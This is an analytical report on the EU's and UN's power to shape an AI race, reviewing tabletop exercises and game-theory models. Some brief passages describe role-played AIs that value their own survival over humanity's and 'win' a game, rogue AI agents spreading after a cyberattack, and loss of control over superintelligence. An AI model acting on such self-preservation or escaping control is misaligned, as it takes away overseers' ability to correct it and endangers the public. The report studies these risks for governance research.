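# The EU and the UN as players in AI strategy: their power to regulate and coordinate

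## What are supranational bodies, and how do the EU and the UN differ?

The European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN) are organisations that states created by treaty to deal with matters no government handles well alone. The EU joins 27 European countries in a single market with common laws. The UN has 193 members, almost every country in the world, and its main task is to keep the peace among them. The EU adopted a regulation on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, and the UN has set up new institutions to study and discuss AI. How much either can do depends on the powers its member states have given it, and those powers differ greatly.

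A handful of companies, not the EU or the UN, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot follow. American and Chinese firms also own most of the compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. The most direct control therefore lies with the managers of these firms, who decide what to train and when to release it, and with the governments in Washington and Beijing, which can order a company on their own territory to hand over information or stop work. The EU and the UN have to influence them from outside. The EU can at least set conditions for selling to its inhabitants, some 450 million people according to the European Union's *Set-up and location*. The UN has no market of its own and must go through governments.

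### Binding states that disagree

An intergovernmental body acts mainly through agreement among its member governments, and each member can usually veto a proposal. A supranational body can bind its member states, or people and firms within them, even when some members disagree. The University of Portsmouth's teaching text *Sovereignty, Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism* (2013) describes these as two ends of a continuum, on which a single organisation can be more supranational for some subjects than for others.

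The Portsmouth text distinguishes the legal right to rule a territory from the practical ability to control what happens there. A government might agree to rules that let others outvote it because it can gain some control by giving up some of that right. For example, a small European country has the legal right to regulate an American AI company, but the company could stop selling there, whereas it would be more reluctant to leave the whole European market.

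The EU is the only clear example of a supranational body among the major organisations, according to E-International Relations' *Introduction to International Governmental Organisations*. *The ABC of EU Law*, from the Publications Office of the European Union, describes two early judgments by the EU's Court of Justice that did much to make it one. In the 1963 case, the Dutch transport company Van Gend & Loos objected to an import duty on a German chemical that was higher than the duty on earlier imports. The treaty among the member states forbade such increases, but an ordinary treaty creates obligations between governments rather than to companies. The Court held that this treaty had created a new legal order, whose subjects include the nationals of the member states as well as the states themselves. A year later, in *Costa v ENEL*, an Italian shareholder in a nationalised power company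 refused to pay an electricity bill, arguing that the nationalisation broke the treaty. The Court ruled that domestic law cannot override law that stems from the treaty.

An EU regulation therefore applies directly to an AI developer, without 27 parliaments having to copy the text into national law, and no single government can exempt a favoured company by passing its own law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, works this way. But EU institutions can act only in the areas that the treaties list, and they cannot add new ones themselves. Governments also still look for unanimity in many cases where a majority would be enough, according to the University of Portsmouth text.

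The UN is much less supranational than the EU. It describes itself in *UN Structure* as "neither a supra-State nor a government of governments". It has no army, levies no taxes and depends on what its members are willing to contribute. Most of its organs can only make recommendations.

The Security Council is a partial exception. All 193 UN members must comply with its decisions, including the 178 that don't have a seat on it at any given time, and it can impose sanctions or authorise the use of force. But its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can each veto a substantive decision, so the Council is supranational for the other 188 countries but, in effect, intergovernmental for these five. They include the two governments with the most control over frontier AI, the United States and China.

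### The main organs

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, manages the budget and checks that member states apply EU law correctly. The Council of the European Union consists of national ministers, who vote on most subjects by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, adopts laws jointly with the Council and approves the budget. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and reviews whether the other institutions have acted legally. It can also penalise a member state that the Commission brings before it, as the Greek Region of Attica's *European Union* guide explains.

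The European Council and the Council of Europe are often confused. The European Council is the meeting of the EU's heads of state or government, which sets political direction but passes no laws. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation with 46 members, and it requires unanimity on all important questions.

At the UN, every member has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Main Bodies*, important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, need a two-thirds majority, and the rest need a simple majority. The Assembly can speak for the world's governments as no other body can, but it has few powers to make binding decisions. The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and serves a renewable five-year term. The office has prestige but very little power to command. According to E-International Relations, the Secretary-General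 and the staff cannot act on their own and can only appeal to member states. The UN system also includes specialised agencies, such as the Universal Postal Union and the International Telecommunication Union. Each handles a technical field and has its own founding treaty, members and budget.

| | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 27 European states | 193 states |
| Ability to bind states | Yes, in the areas the treaties list, often against the will of an outvoted minority | Mainly through the Security Council, if no permanent member uses its veto |
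| Ability to bind firms | Yes, directly | No; governments must apply UN decisions to firms through national law |
| Enforcement | The Commission can take states to the Court, which can impose penalties; some EU laws also allow fines on firms | Sanctions or force, if the Security Council agrees and members supply the means |
| Budget | Roughly €190 billion for 2026 | Regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, and a separate $5.1 billion for peacekeeping |

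The UN figures come from *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, and exclude the specialised agencies. The EU's budget is more than twenty times as large, but this gap exaggerates the difference in their power to regulate, because much of the EU's money goes to farmers and poorer regions. The EU's staff is fairly small. According to the European Union, it employs around 60,000 people, while the French finance ministry alone employs about 140,000.

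### Delegation and its controls

Political scientists call the relationship between states and these bodies delegation. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define it in *Delegation under anarchy* as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". The states are the principals and the organisation is the agent. The grant has limits in time or scope, and the states must be able to take it back.

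Instead of delegating, governments can act alone, or they can agree on a common policy and carry it out through their own laws, as they did when they restricted ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Hawkins and colleagues argue that, for a given set of benefits, states are less likely to delegate the more their preferences diverge, and also when the voting rules don't match the real distribution of power. Frontier AI looks like a hard case on both counts, because the two leading states are rivals and would hold only two of 193 votes in a body that gave each country one vote.

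States that delegate power to a supranational body keep several means of control, including appointments. The UN's search for a new Secretary-General in late 2026 is an example. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December. His successor must be recommended by the Security Council, which takes nine votes and no veto, and then appointed by the General Assembly. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, leaked results gave the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, which can veto a candidate, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). On 4 December the Council still had no agreed candidate, as ABC News reported in *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A candidate who had alarmed Washington or Beijing, over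 AI or any other issue, would face the same obstacle.

Members also have power over the UN through its funding. The United States must pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and China 20%, and in July 2026 neither had paid in full, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that month that the regular budget had no cash beyond August. He expected American arrears to reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if no payment came, as Xinhua reported in *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Part of the cause was a 75-year-old rule that made the UN credit unspent funds back to its members, even funds it had never received. The General Assembly suspended that practice for a four-year trial. In October Guterres still had to ask governments to pay in full and on time, and he proposed a smaller budget for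 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The UN's two largest funders, both late in paying, are thus also the governments that an effective UN policy on AI would most need to restrain.

Member states routinely control these bodies through votes. Ministers in the Council of the EU can amend or reject what the Commission proposes, and the General Assembly has to approve the UN's budget. As a last resort, a state can leave. The Court of Justice in *Costa* described the transfer of powers to the European institutions as a permanent limitation of sovereignty, yet the United Kingdom took its powers back by leaving. British voters chose to leave in June 2016, but the country did not withdraw until January 2020, and it stayed in the single market until the end of that year.

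Despite these controls, supranational bodies have some independence from their member governments. This comes partly from expertise, since their specialised staff often know an issue better than the ministers who supervise them. They can also shape the agenda. EU laws in principle start with a Commission proposal, so governments usually bargain over a text that the Commission has drafted. Permanent staff also stay in their posts when national governments fall, and they remember what those governments promised.

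Hawkins and colleagues define autonomy as the room to manoeuvre that an agent still has once controls are in place. They distinguish it from discretion, which is the freedom that principals deliberately grant by setting a goal and leaving the method open. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. The same could happen to future inspectors of AI data centres, so a broad mandate would be weak evidence that they could work freely.

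### Player, forum or tool

An international body is a player, in the sense used in games and models, if it has aims distinct from those of its strongest members, can make moves without asking them each time, and can change what others gain or lose by making those moves. A body that fails this test may still matter as a forum, where states meet, or as a tool, which states use for their own ends. In a block of flats, for example, the management company that can bill the owners for a new roof is a player, the annual residents' meeting is a forum, and the rule book is a tool when one resident uses it to complain about another's noise.

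The division into actors, forums and tools comes from the political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Choices and Methods in the Study of International Organizations*. Hurd's example of an actor is the International Criminal Court, which issued an arrest warrant for the president of Sudan. Some governments promised to carry it out and others to ignore it, but from then on the president risked arrest. The yearly meeting of leaders at the General Assembly is closer to a pure forum, and much of its value lies in the side meetings. Hurd's example of a tool is the International Monetary Fund, which some governments blame for unpopular policies they might have adopted anyway.

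Hurd argues that the UN can be more than a forum. Some people deny this, including the American official John Bolton, who said that the UN "does not exist", meaning that there are only states that sometimes meet in its building. Hurd points to the American effort to win Security Council approval for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If the Council were just a room, its approval would have added nothing to the support of the same states one by one, and the United States would have had no reason to seek it. This is a good argument, but it proves only limited influence, since the United States failed to get approval and invaded anyway. On Hurd's account, the Council still made the invasion and occupation more costly, because people generally believed the war was illegal.

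The opposite mistake is to infer a body's power from its charter. The UN Charter lets the Security Council respond as it sees fit to anything it identifies as a threat to peace, but the Council depends on troops that members choose to lend. States can also bypass a body. In the early 1980s the UN Secretary-General had a plan for settling the conflict over who should govern Cambodia, but a few South-East Asian governments kept the UN largely out of the process. The plan went ahead only in 1991, as the Paris agreement, after the region's politics had shifted.

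States fight over these roles when they design a new body. During the founding of the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted an instrument for the Security Council and others to use, while most countries insisted on a court that could open cases on its own initiative. The same organisation can also change roles from one issue to the next, so the test has to be applied to a particular organ and a particular decision. The European Commission passes the test where EU law lets it act against a company without a new vote by the member states. The UN Secretary-General has aims and a public voice, but almost no power to harm an AI developer's interests. The Security Council could do so, provided that neither the United States nor China vetoed the decision.

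## How do AI strategy exercises represent the EU and the UN?

Some researchers study the AI race through tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in a scenario and a facilitator tells them the results of their decisions. Designers of these games usually create teams for the United States, China and one or two AI companies. A few games have a team for Europe, and only one has had a role for the UN, in its early trials.

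### How a tabletop exercise works

The players split into teams, and each team receives a role, some goals and a description of the world. In every turn, the teams first negotiate, either all together or in private. Each team then commits to its moves, usually without knowing what the others have chosen. Moves can be open, such as proposing a treaty, or hidden, such as stealing a rival's research. The facilitator works out how the moves interact, often rolling dice when the result is uncertain, and then describes the new state of the world.

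Suppose the American team publicly bans chip exports while the Chinese team secretly hacks an American AI company. The facilitator might tell everyone that the ban has slowed Chinese research, but tell only the Chinese team that the hack succeeded. The American team would then start the next round of negotiations with too much confidence in its lead.

Role play suits questions where the result depends on how several parties react to each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much better.

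### Intelligence Rising

The most detailed record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game that three researchers based in Britain and the United States have run for AI companies, think tanks, universities and others. Two of its four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side.

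Each turn stands for two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances lead to others. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret. With only two policy actions, a team always has to neglect something. For example, an American team that uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety.

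The facilitator scores each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power, and uses these scores to decide what happens. The technology tree leads up to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) collects what the three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and teams often broke these agreements to gain an advantage over those who kept them.

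The facilitators have an optional rule called the defection check. Once the teams have agreed on a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat. How easy it is to cheat depends on how much effort the teams put into checking that everyone complies. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity tried to cheat. In an example from the article, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, but secretly keeps advancing them.

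This rule could include an international body, though not as a team. In real life, data centre inspectors might come from a UN agency or from the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. In the game, such inspectors just make cheating harder by some amount. They can't demand more access, catch a cheat early or give in to a powerful member, as the UN's inspectors in Iraq were under pressure to do. So the game treats verification as something that teams buy, and it can't show whether the inspectors would do their job.

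Several of the facilitators' other observations suggest that an outside check on the companies would be useful, if one were possible. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. At least one team took up the cause of AI safety in almost every game, but this didn't reliably lead to a good ending. These teams had research budgets or armies, so a UN official who could only speak publicly would presumably achieve less. A good ending was most likely when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over years and signed treaties with rigorous verification, but even then a dice roll usually decided the outcome.

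Before the designers settled on the four teams in 2019, they ran free-form sessions with a wide range of roles, and Avin and colleagues list the EU and the UN among them. In one session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and newspaper reports that someone had built human-level AI. The newspaper's sources put the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

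The Commission and the European Council each have a president, but neither can commit the EU's 27 governments the way an American president can commit the US government. The role of EU president therefore made the EU simpler and more powerful than it is.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote in a footnote that, in the free-form trials, teams with neither advanced AI research of their own nor the authority to govern it directly had very few moves and tended not to affect the game much. The facilitators think extra actors might be just as marginal in reality, but they also recommend a larger wargame that includes many more of them.

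This is the most direct evidence from any of these exercises on whether a body like the UN could change an AI race, but it is weak. It is a recollection of unstructured games, with no count of the sessions and no list of the teams that had little effect. It also applies less well to the EU than to the UN, because the EU has since gained some of the authority those early teams lacked, while the UN has gained nothing comparable. The EU had no AI law when the designers ran these trials, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce rules against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

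### Exercises with a seat for Europe

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems improve themselves and surpass humans by the end of 2027. It has also built a tabletop exercise around that kind of rapid progress. The roles vary between versions. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a version from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has roles for the US government, a leading American AI company and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, including Europe and the UN.

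The AI researcher Steven Adler took part in a session with a dozen players, one of whom represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll at the start determined that it would value its own survival over the good of humanity.

The exercise has also included a player representing Europe. A participant described two of these games. In one, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, while the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in real life. China couldn't get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

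The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage. When the United States proposes a pause, it gives up a race it would probably win, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal that leaves China a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has little to offer an American government that doesn't fear losing control of AI. In the game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. Time was also short, because the scenario started about nine months before superintelligence.

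By the same reasoning, if China has too little to offer the United States, then the EU and the UN would find it even harder to offer enough, because they have far less compute. But two games with different assumptions can't isolate a single cause. The European player's task was also to do what people expect of Europe, so the game didn't test bolder moves, such as backing the Chinese proposal and threatening to close the European market to American AI.

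Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, gives Europe a larger part in a simulation built for a retreat. The five teams are the US government, China, a leading AI company, a smaller company focused on safety, and Europe with its allies. They play six rounds, each representing about six months. Teams submit their moves in secret, and an AI model determines the results without dice. No results are public, so the simulation is useful only as an illustration of how designers see Europe.

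Contrary Research's *EU & Global Coalition*, the briefing for the European team, describes the team as the world's "regulatory superpower" but adds that "regulation without capability is just words". The team starts with 70 points out of 100 for regulatory authority, 65 for stability (the chance of avoiding a catastrophe), 60 for coalition strength and 40 for economic relevance. Its assets include the AI Act and a market of 450 million consumers. Its weaknesses include the lack of a frontier AI company, a shortage of chips, slow procedures, and the risk that the United States and China make a deal without it.

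This is a fair list, but the team overstates Europe's unity. It combines the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and a group of allied nations, which can act together as soon as the players around one table agree. In reality they would need a deal between the EU, Britain and several governments elsewhere. The briefing also overstates Europe's paralysis by presenting it as dependent on a fragile unanimity among 27 countries. Most EU laws don't need unanimity, and neither does enforcing the AI Act.

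### RAND's exercises for governments

The research organisation RAND has instead run exercises in which all the players belong to a single government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national Cabinet over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable model that had few safeguards and was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

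All three countries belong to the EU, but the EU's institutions were not represented. The officials found that they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and thought that public funding and procurement could give them leverage to learn more. RAND published the report on 1 July 2026, a month before the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began. Officials playing the same game today could also ask the Commission to use the Act to demand information.

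The officials also struggled because the state had backed FlowGPT, so acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. This is an argument for moving such decisions to the European level, because the Commission would usually have less of a stake in a company backed by one country, although that country would certainly lobby it. But the officials also found multilateral negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and they wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly.

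In RAND's American exercises, nobody plays allies or international bodies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts systems across the United States. The players take the roles of members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

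The players discussed other countries as suspects or possible partners. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, they favoured a broad coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. No player represented an international organisation, although the rogue AI case might seem to call for one.

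Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of another scenario, in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year and an American company asks Washington for help. Players who mainly feared falling behind wanted to counter China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were open to an understanding with China. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten more exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus. The question was again how the United States should respond. These reports cover only a small part of RAND's work. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of such games, some with international partners.

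RAND wrote these scenarios to find out what officials would want to know and which plans they lack, and the scenarios serve that purpose well. They can't measure anyone's influence, because RAND prepares both turns in advance. In the European sessions, the open-weight model arrived in the second turn and removed the government's leverage regardless of what the Cabinet had decided in the first.

### Does any exercise give the UN a team?

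Of the exercises described above, only the early trials of Intelligence Rising let someone play the UN, and their designers reported no results for that role. Contrary Research uses the UN only as a metaphor in its simulation, calling the two minutes of open debate in each round "your UN General Assembly moment". The teams then make private deals, which the rules describe as the part "where the real game happens". In the previous section's terms, the UN appears as a forum, and a fairly unimportant one.

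UN staff do take part in exercises of their own. On 6 May 2026, during Geneva Cyber Week, the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) ran a crisis simulation for cybersecurity and technology staff from across the UN system and other international organisations. According to UNICC (2026), participants dealt with disrupted operations, misinformation, legal problems and reputational damage as AI sped up the threats and the decisions. The exercise tested whether the UN can keep its own systems running, not whether it could influence the US government, the Chinese government or an AI company.

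| Exercise | Teams or roles | Europe | UN | How results come about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | United States, China, two companies | Only in early trials | Only in early trials | Facilitator, with dice |
| AI Futures Project | United States, China, AI company, AIs and others | A role in some versions | No role in the versions above | Facilitator, with dice |
| Contrary | United States, China, two companies, Europe and allies | A shared team with Britain and others | A name for the open debate | AI model, without dice |
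| RAND in Europe | One national Cabinet | Member state only | No team | RAND writes both turns in advance |
| RAND in the United States | US National Security Council | Outside the room | Outside the room | RAND writes both turns in advance |

### Written scenarios

Written scenarios need no players and can follow a law or a vote over several years, so they tend to give institutions more space. *Europe 2031*, by a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors, tells the story of Florence Dubois, a fictional Commission official. It follows real events until mid-2026 and is speculative after that. On its main path, Europe's leaders announce investments and a buy-European policy but don't develop anything the United States would be afraid to lose.

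The EU acts as a regulator in this story. The Commission charges an American AI company under the AI Act in 2026. Two years later, experts want the AI Office to stop developers from using models whose reasoning humans can't read, but it can't because it is understaffed and already busy with proceedings against two American companies.

In 2029 Washington caps foreign sales of access to American frontier AI, and Europe's allocation falls by roughly half. After four months of assessment, the Commission proposes countermeasures under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU law for retaliating against economic pressure. These include tariffs on American digital services and, if Washington escalates, possible limits on exports by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The proposal falls short of a qualified majority. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and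 the three Baltic states oppose it, and Italy abstains.

These seven countries have only about 28% of the EU's population. If all the others had voted in favour, the proposal would have cleared both thresholds for a qualified majority. For the vote to fail, another large country such as Spain would have had to withhold its support too. The list of countries may be incomplete, but the example shows how easily a writer can assume that the EU is paralysed without checking the voting rule. A tabletop exercise with actual votes would have shown that these seven countries could not block the proposal alone.

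By 2031 in the story, ASML is Europe's last source of leverage, and the United States and China both threaten Europe to get control of it. Dubois later regrets that Germany, France and the Netherlands didn't form a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, most of which also had important leverage, such as key links in the chip supply chain. She thinks this smaller group might have succeeded where the EU's 27 members could not. The UN plays no part in the story.

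The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, covers a wider range of futures in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It sorts its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is, and gives each one two endings. In the scenario "Plateau", progress slows by 2026 because developers run short of useful data. American investment stalls, and Europe gains ground with smaller, cheaper models that run locally. Real progress in 2026 was much faster, but the scenario is still useful for comparison because it ties Europe's position to assumptions that most exercises fix before anyone makes a move. For example, an exercise that assumes rapid progress in a few American companies makes Europe weak from the start.

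### What the exercises can and can't prove

The results of these exercises depend heavily on the assumptions their designers build in. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments took the initiative. They then observed that governments are slow and that companies outpace them in most games. The players could in principle have prevented this, so the observation has some value, but it isn't independent evidence that regulators will fail.

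The period each turn represents and the time players have to decide their moves also partly determine whether a slow institution can matter. In a game with two-year turns, a regulator could investigate a company and fine it before the next move, but with one-month turns the same investigation might not finish before the game ends. Contrary's players have only two minutes to decide on six months of policy.

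Facilitators have almost as much influence as designers. If the European team threatens to ban a model, the facilitator has to decide whether the company gives in, with few precedents as a guide. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that their impressions aren't independent of one another, because they also helped to design the game and write the study, and regularly exchanged lessons. They also acknowledge that they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

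The players came from narrow circles too. The organisers of Intelligence Rising found groups by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and three in Belgium. In RAND's four runs of the cyberattack scenario, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former American officials filled the other 17. These players know a lot about AI, but many have probably never negotiated in the Council of the EU or at the UN. Avin and colleagues also cite research by Babcock and others in which role-players interpreted the same material differently depending on their role. Players who read in their briefing that Europe's regulation is "just words" are likely to treat it that way.

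The exercises also don't each count as separate evidence, because several of them share a source. The AI Futures Project and Contrary both build on *AI 2027*. CFG says in its account of its methods that it exchanged ideas informally with existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

Most of the record is also out of date on the EU, because the last of the 43 games took place two years before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The facilitators introduced a "policy tree" in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing frontier AI, but they excluded the games that used it from their study.

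Intelligence Rising's designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and the game's pace proved more accurate than their own forecasts. The weakness of actors without compute or legal authority doesn't seem to come only from the rules, because teams playing such actors also found little to do in the free-form trials, which had hardly any rules. The exercises therefore give some reason to doubt that the UN could restrain an AI race on its own. They are much less informative about the EU, because none has let a team use the Commission's present powers against a company that needs European customers.

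### What a fairer test would look like

A fairer test would be to play the same scenario many times, with a team playing the Commission in half of the games and the facilitator following a fixed script for it in the other half. The organisers would decide beforehand what to measure, such as whether a company delays a release, hands over information, or keeps an agreement it has signed. This would test whether the Commission can change what others gain or lose, which is the hardest part of being a player. A seat in the game already gives it the other two parts, aims and moves.

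The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, so 20 games of each type would take about as long. That would be enough to detect a large effect, such as agreements in ten games out of 20 instead of three, but a small effect would be indistinguishable from the randomness of the dice rolls.

The roles would have to match real EU and UN bodies. Commission players would need the AI Act's actual powers and deadlines, and other players would vote as national ministers under the qualified-majority rule. Intelligence Rising already does something like this for the United States, where a government that tries to nationalise a company has to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress. The companies' scores should include their European revenue, so that a threat to close the EU market puts part of their score at risk. For the UN, five players would hold vetoes in the Security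 Council, and the Secretary-General could make statements and proposals but could not give orders.

The defection check would be a good place to test an inspectorate. In some games the inspectorate could choose its own sites and publish its findings, and in others it would need permission from the Security Council. If cheating were equally common in both, the independence of inspectors would matter less than many people assume. The organisers should also vary the starting date and the length of a turn, and ask people who had no part in the design to judge the results.

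Finding suitable players should be possible. The EU's cybersecurity agency held its Cyber Europe exercise on 10 and 11 June 2026, with simulated attacks on ports and railways. More than 5,000 people from national agencies, EU bodies and industry took part, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). An AI exercise could recruit a few dozen people from the same organisations, including some from the AI Office and the companies it supervises.

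## What can an international body change in an AI race, according to formal models?

Formal models are narrower than role-play but more exact. An analyst lists each side's options, assigns each side a payoff for every combination of choices (a number for how much it values the result) and works out what a self-interested player would do. The main models of the AI race have two players, either the United States and China or two unnamed countries like them. The EU and the UN are not players in these models, so an international body can affect the outcome only by changing the payoffs or what each country believes about the other.

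### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries that each choose a pace of development without knowing the other's choice. A country can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

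Suppose the winner gets 10 points, the loser gets 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of winning. The table below shows the expected payoffs with a shared loss of 1 point. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the country choosing the row.

| | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

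This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 7 points instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the other accelerates too, so each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 5 points when they could have had 6. A promise to hold back wouldn't help, because each country would still gain by breaking it.

If the shared cost rises to 4 points and everything else stays the same, the game changes.

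| | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Accelerate** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, but its best response to a rival that accelerates is still to accelerate. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do.

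Abraham and colleagues give a formula for whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Let A be the winner's payoff, B the loser's payoff, x the chance of winning for a country that holds back alone, and c the shared cost. Ignoring c, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which in the example is 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in an assurance game if c is greater.

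The same numbers can be used to calculate how much trust an assurance game requires. Accelerating always gains a country 2 points, but it adds the 4-point loss only if the other country holds back, since otherwise the other country causes that loss anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other country does the same is above 2/4, or 50%. Each side can be less certain of the other when the race is more dangerous. With a shared loss of 10 points, any chance above 20% would be enough.

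This calculation assumes that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might add to the risk. If it added enough risk, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Another version of the model has many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats today loses its partner's cooperation tomorrow. But the game ends when AGI arrives, so no one can punish the winner afterwards. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. This is a reason to set up an institution early, while both sides still expect the race to last.

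### Which game fits the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first. A rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The country that built superintelligence would also be in danger if it lost control of a system that could defeat a superpower, and the few people controlling the system could overthrow the country's government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

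That preference isn't always enough. In one of their examples, the American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would build. But if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would do better to wait.

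Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, comes closer to the pessimistic view, arguing that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if certain conditions on the payoffs hold, including that each player does better by racing, whatever the others do. Dasdan also compares AI with past successes in arms control and judges it less favourable for coordination on most of eight dimensions. The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is mainly about the payoffs, which nobody can measure directly. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so two countries facing the same danger may see themselves as playing different games. The cheating in Intelligence Rising doesn't settle the disagreement either, since a team might cheat because it wants to win or because it expects the others to cheat.

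The two countries may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning, and the model has four possible situations. It doesn't include an international body, but the payoffs suggest what one could contribute in each situation.

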